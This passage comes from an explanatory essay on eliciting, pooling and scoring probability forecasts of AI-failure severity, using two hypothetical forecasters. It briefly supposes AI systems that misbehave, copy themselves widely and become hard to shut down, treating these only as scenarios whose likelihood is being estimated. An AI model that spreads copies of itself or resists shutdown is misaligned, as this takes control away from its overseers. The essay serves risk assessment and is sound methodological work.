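| If so, does any reach level 3? | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| If so, does any reach level 4? | 33% | 10% | 3.3 |

The ratio of A's probability to B's rises at every step, although the gap in percentage points grows from 10 to 25 and then levels off at 23. The four ratios multiply to 10, the ratio of A's 10% to B's 1% for level 4, and the last step contributes the most. If B adopted only A's 90% for level 1, B's probability of a level-4 event would rise from 1% to 1.1%. Adopting only A's 33% for the last step would raise it to 3.3%.

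So A and B have little reason to argue about whether AI systems will misbehave. They would do better to discuss what keeps a $10 billion failure from becoming a trillion-dollar one. A might think that many companies will run copies of the same system, so they would all share its flaws. B might think that people will shut everything down after the first few days. They can't determine who is right from the ratios, and a level-4 event could also come from a separate failure instead of growing out of a level-3 one.

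### Assuming that progress is gradual

A and B suspect, as Shah and Kokotajlo did, that their real disagreement is about whether AI progress will be discontinuous. Both think a disaster people survive is more likely if AI improves gradually, because the world will then spend longer with systems that can do enormous damage but can't take over. They agree on a test for whether progress is gradual and give new probabilities for level 4.

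| | Chance that progress is gradual | Level 4 if gradual | Level 4 if abrupt | Level 4 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1% |

The overall figures match their earlier answers. For A, 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% is 10%, and for B, 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 0.2% is 1%.

If both forecasters assume gradual progress, the gap between them grows from 9 points to 13.8. If both assume abrupt progress, it shrinks to 4.8 points, but A's probability is then 25 times B's instead of 10 times. Their disagreement about discontinuity hides part of their disagreement about disasters, because B is more confident of gradual progress, which both consider more likely to produce a level-4 event, and this brings B's overall figure closer to A's. If A adopted B's 80% probability of gradual progress, A's chance of a level-4 event would rise to 13% and the gap between their overall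 figures would widen.

They might find a crux in a question suggested by the last row of the previous table, such as whether a misbehaving AI that had copied itself widely would be hard to shut down. Suppose A gives this a 75% chance and B gives it 5%. If shutdown would be hard, A puts level 4 at 13% and B puts it at 10.5%. If it would be easy, they put it at 1% and 0.5%. These numbers also average out to 10% and 1%, but the gap shrinks from 9 points to either 2.5 or 0.5. Nearly all of their disagreement about level 4 comes from their disagreement about how hard shutdown would be, so this question is a crux and discontinuity isn't.

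The conditional numbers deserve less trust than the earlier ones. O'Hagan warns that people find it much harder to judge one quantity while assuming something about another, and that hardly any research examines which of these judgments they make well. A and B shouldn't give much weight to the fact that B said 1.2% rather than 1.5%.

### Whether to average them

A government that consulted A and B might want one number for level 4. The simple average of their probabilities, 10% and 1%, is 5.5%. Another popular method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A's odds are 1 to 9 and B's are 1 to 99, which gives about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. The simple average is 1.7 times that figure. The choice of method makes little difference at the lower levels, where the simple average and the geometric mean give 85% and 86% for level 1, 50% each for level 2, and 20% and 18% for level 3.

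The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same pair of probabilities, 10% and 1%, and argues for their simple average, 5.5%. Its main objection to averaging odds is that the pooled probabilities may not sum to 100%. If we pool A's and B's highest-level distributions this way, one outcome at a time, the five probabilities sum to only 96%. We could rescale them to 100%, but then the answer for level 4 would depend on how many other levels the scale had. Some readers replied that the best method is an empirical question, and that averaging odds has done better on single yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Both arguments have merit, but the simple average is more convenient for a severity scale because it gives the same answers whether we average the exceedance probabilities or the highest-level distributions.

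Equal weights may also be unfair to the better forecaster. Cooke's method, the best-known alternative to SHELF, weights experts by how well they answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organizers can check. Experts gain weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they say it will, and if those ranges are narrow. Experts who do too badly get no weight.

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, tried both methods with three experts on motor neuron disease and ten seed questions. SHELF beat a plain average on all three of their measures of accuracy. Cooke's method had the best central estimates but was about level with the plain average on the other two measures. It gave one expert no weight and the other two 52% and 48%. Without the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people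 instead of percentages, the excluded expert would have had the most weight, at 45%. Ten questions are evidently too few to weight experts reliably. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration between two experts would take 1,546 judgments.

A and B could write seed questions about level-1 failures over the next six months. But someone who is good at predicting deleted databases may not be good at predicting trillion-dollar disasters, which is where the weights would matter.

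O'Hagan objects to averaging because the result isn't anybody's opinion. If widely copied AI is either easy or hard to shut down, the average of 5.5% may be too high in one case and too low in the other. In SHELF, the group instead agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This doesn't have to be a compromise, since the observer might find A's arguments much stronger. O'Hagan says groups he has worked with have always managed to agree on this basis.

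Forecasters don't always need to agree, though. Some researchers who model AI risk use the IDEA protocol, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) directs the discussion toward the points of greatest disagreement and doesn't require experts to reach a consensus or even change their minds. That suits A and B, who want to understand why they disagree. If the government needs a single figure, it should at least see the 10% and the 1% as well.

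### Scoring the forecasts in 2032

Suppose that the five years pass and the worst event was at level 2. A and B agreed beforehand to use the ranked probability score, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced in 1969. For each level, take the forecaster's exceedance probability Eₖ and subtract 1 if an event reached that level or 0 if none did. Then square the differences and add them up:

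RPS = Σ (Eₖ − oₖ)²,

where oₖ is the 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Some versions, such as the one in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026), also divide by the number of thresholds, which doesn't affect who wins.

| Level | Did an event reach it? | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
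| 2 | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| 3 | No | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| 4 | No | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |
| Total | | 0.27 | 0.41 |

A wins, mostly because B gave an event at level 2 or above less than a 50% chance. The ranked probability score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. It also takes the order of the levels into account. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) points out that two other common scores, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, do not. Suppose the outcome is level 2 and two forecasters both gave it 30%, but one put the remaining 70% on level 1 and the other put it on level 4. The ranked probability score would penalize the first by 0.49 and the second by 0.98, while the logarithmic score would penalize them equally.

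*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the ranked probability score, and A and B's result shows why someone might object to it. Both gave exactly 30% to the outcome that occurred, so they tie on the logarithmic score, which depends only on that probability. A did better on the ranked score because A's remaining 70% was split fairly evenly between milder and more severe outcomes, while most of B's was on milder ones.

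The tie is the better guide to what to conclude. If you thought beforehand that A's and B's distributions were equally likely to be right, an outcome that both gave 30% is no reason to change your mind. A gets the better ranked score whenever the worst event is at level 2 or above, which would have a 40% chance of happening even if B's probabilities were exactly right. B would have the same chance of getting the better score if A's were exactly right.

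Showing which forecaster is better would take many more outcomes. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated contests between a perfect forecaster and several worse ones. Even with 100 independent questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time. A and B get one outcome every five years. If A's distribution is right, the logarithmic scores would take about 13 such periods, on average, to favor A by 20 to 1. If B's is right, they would take about 19 periods, or roughly 95 years, to favor B by as much. A and B could get results sooner by forecasting level-1 events every few months, but they disagree least about those events.
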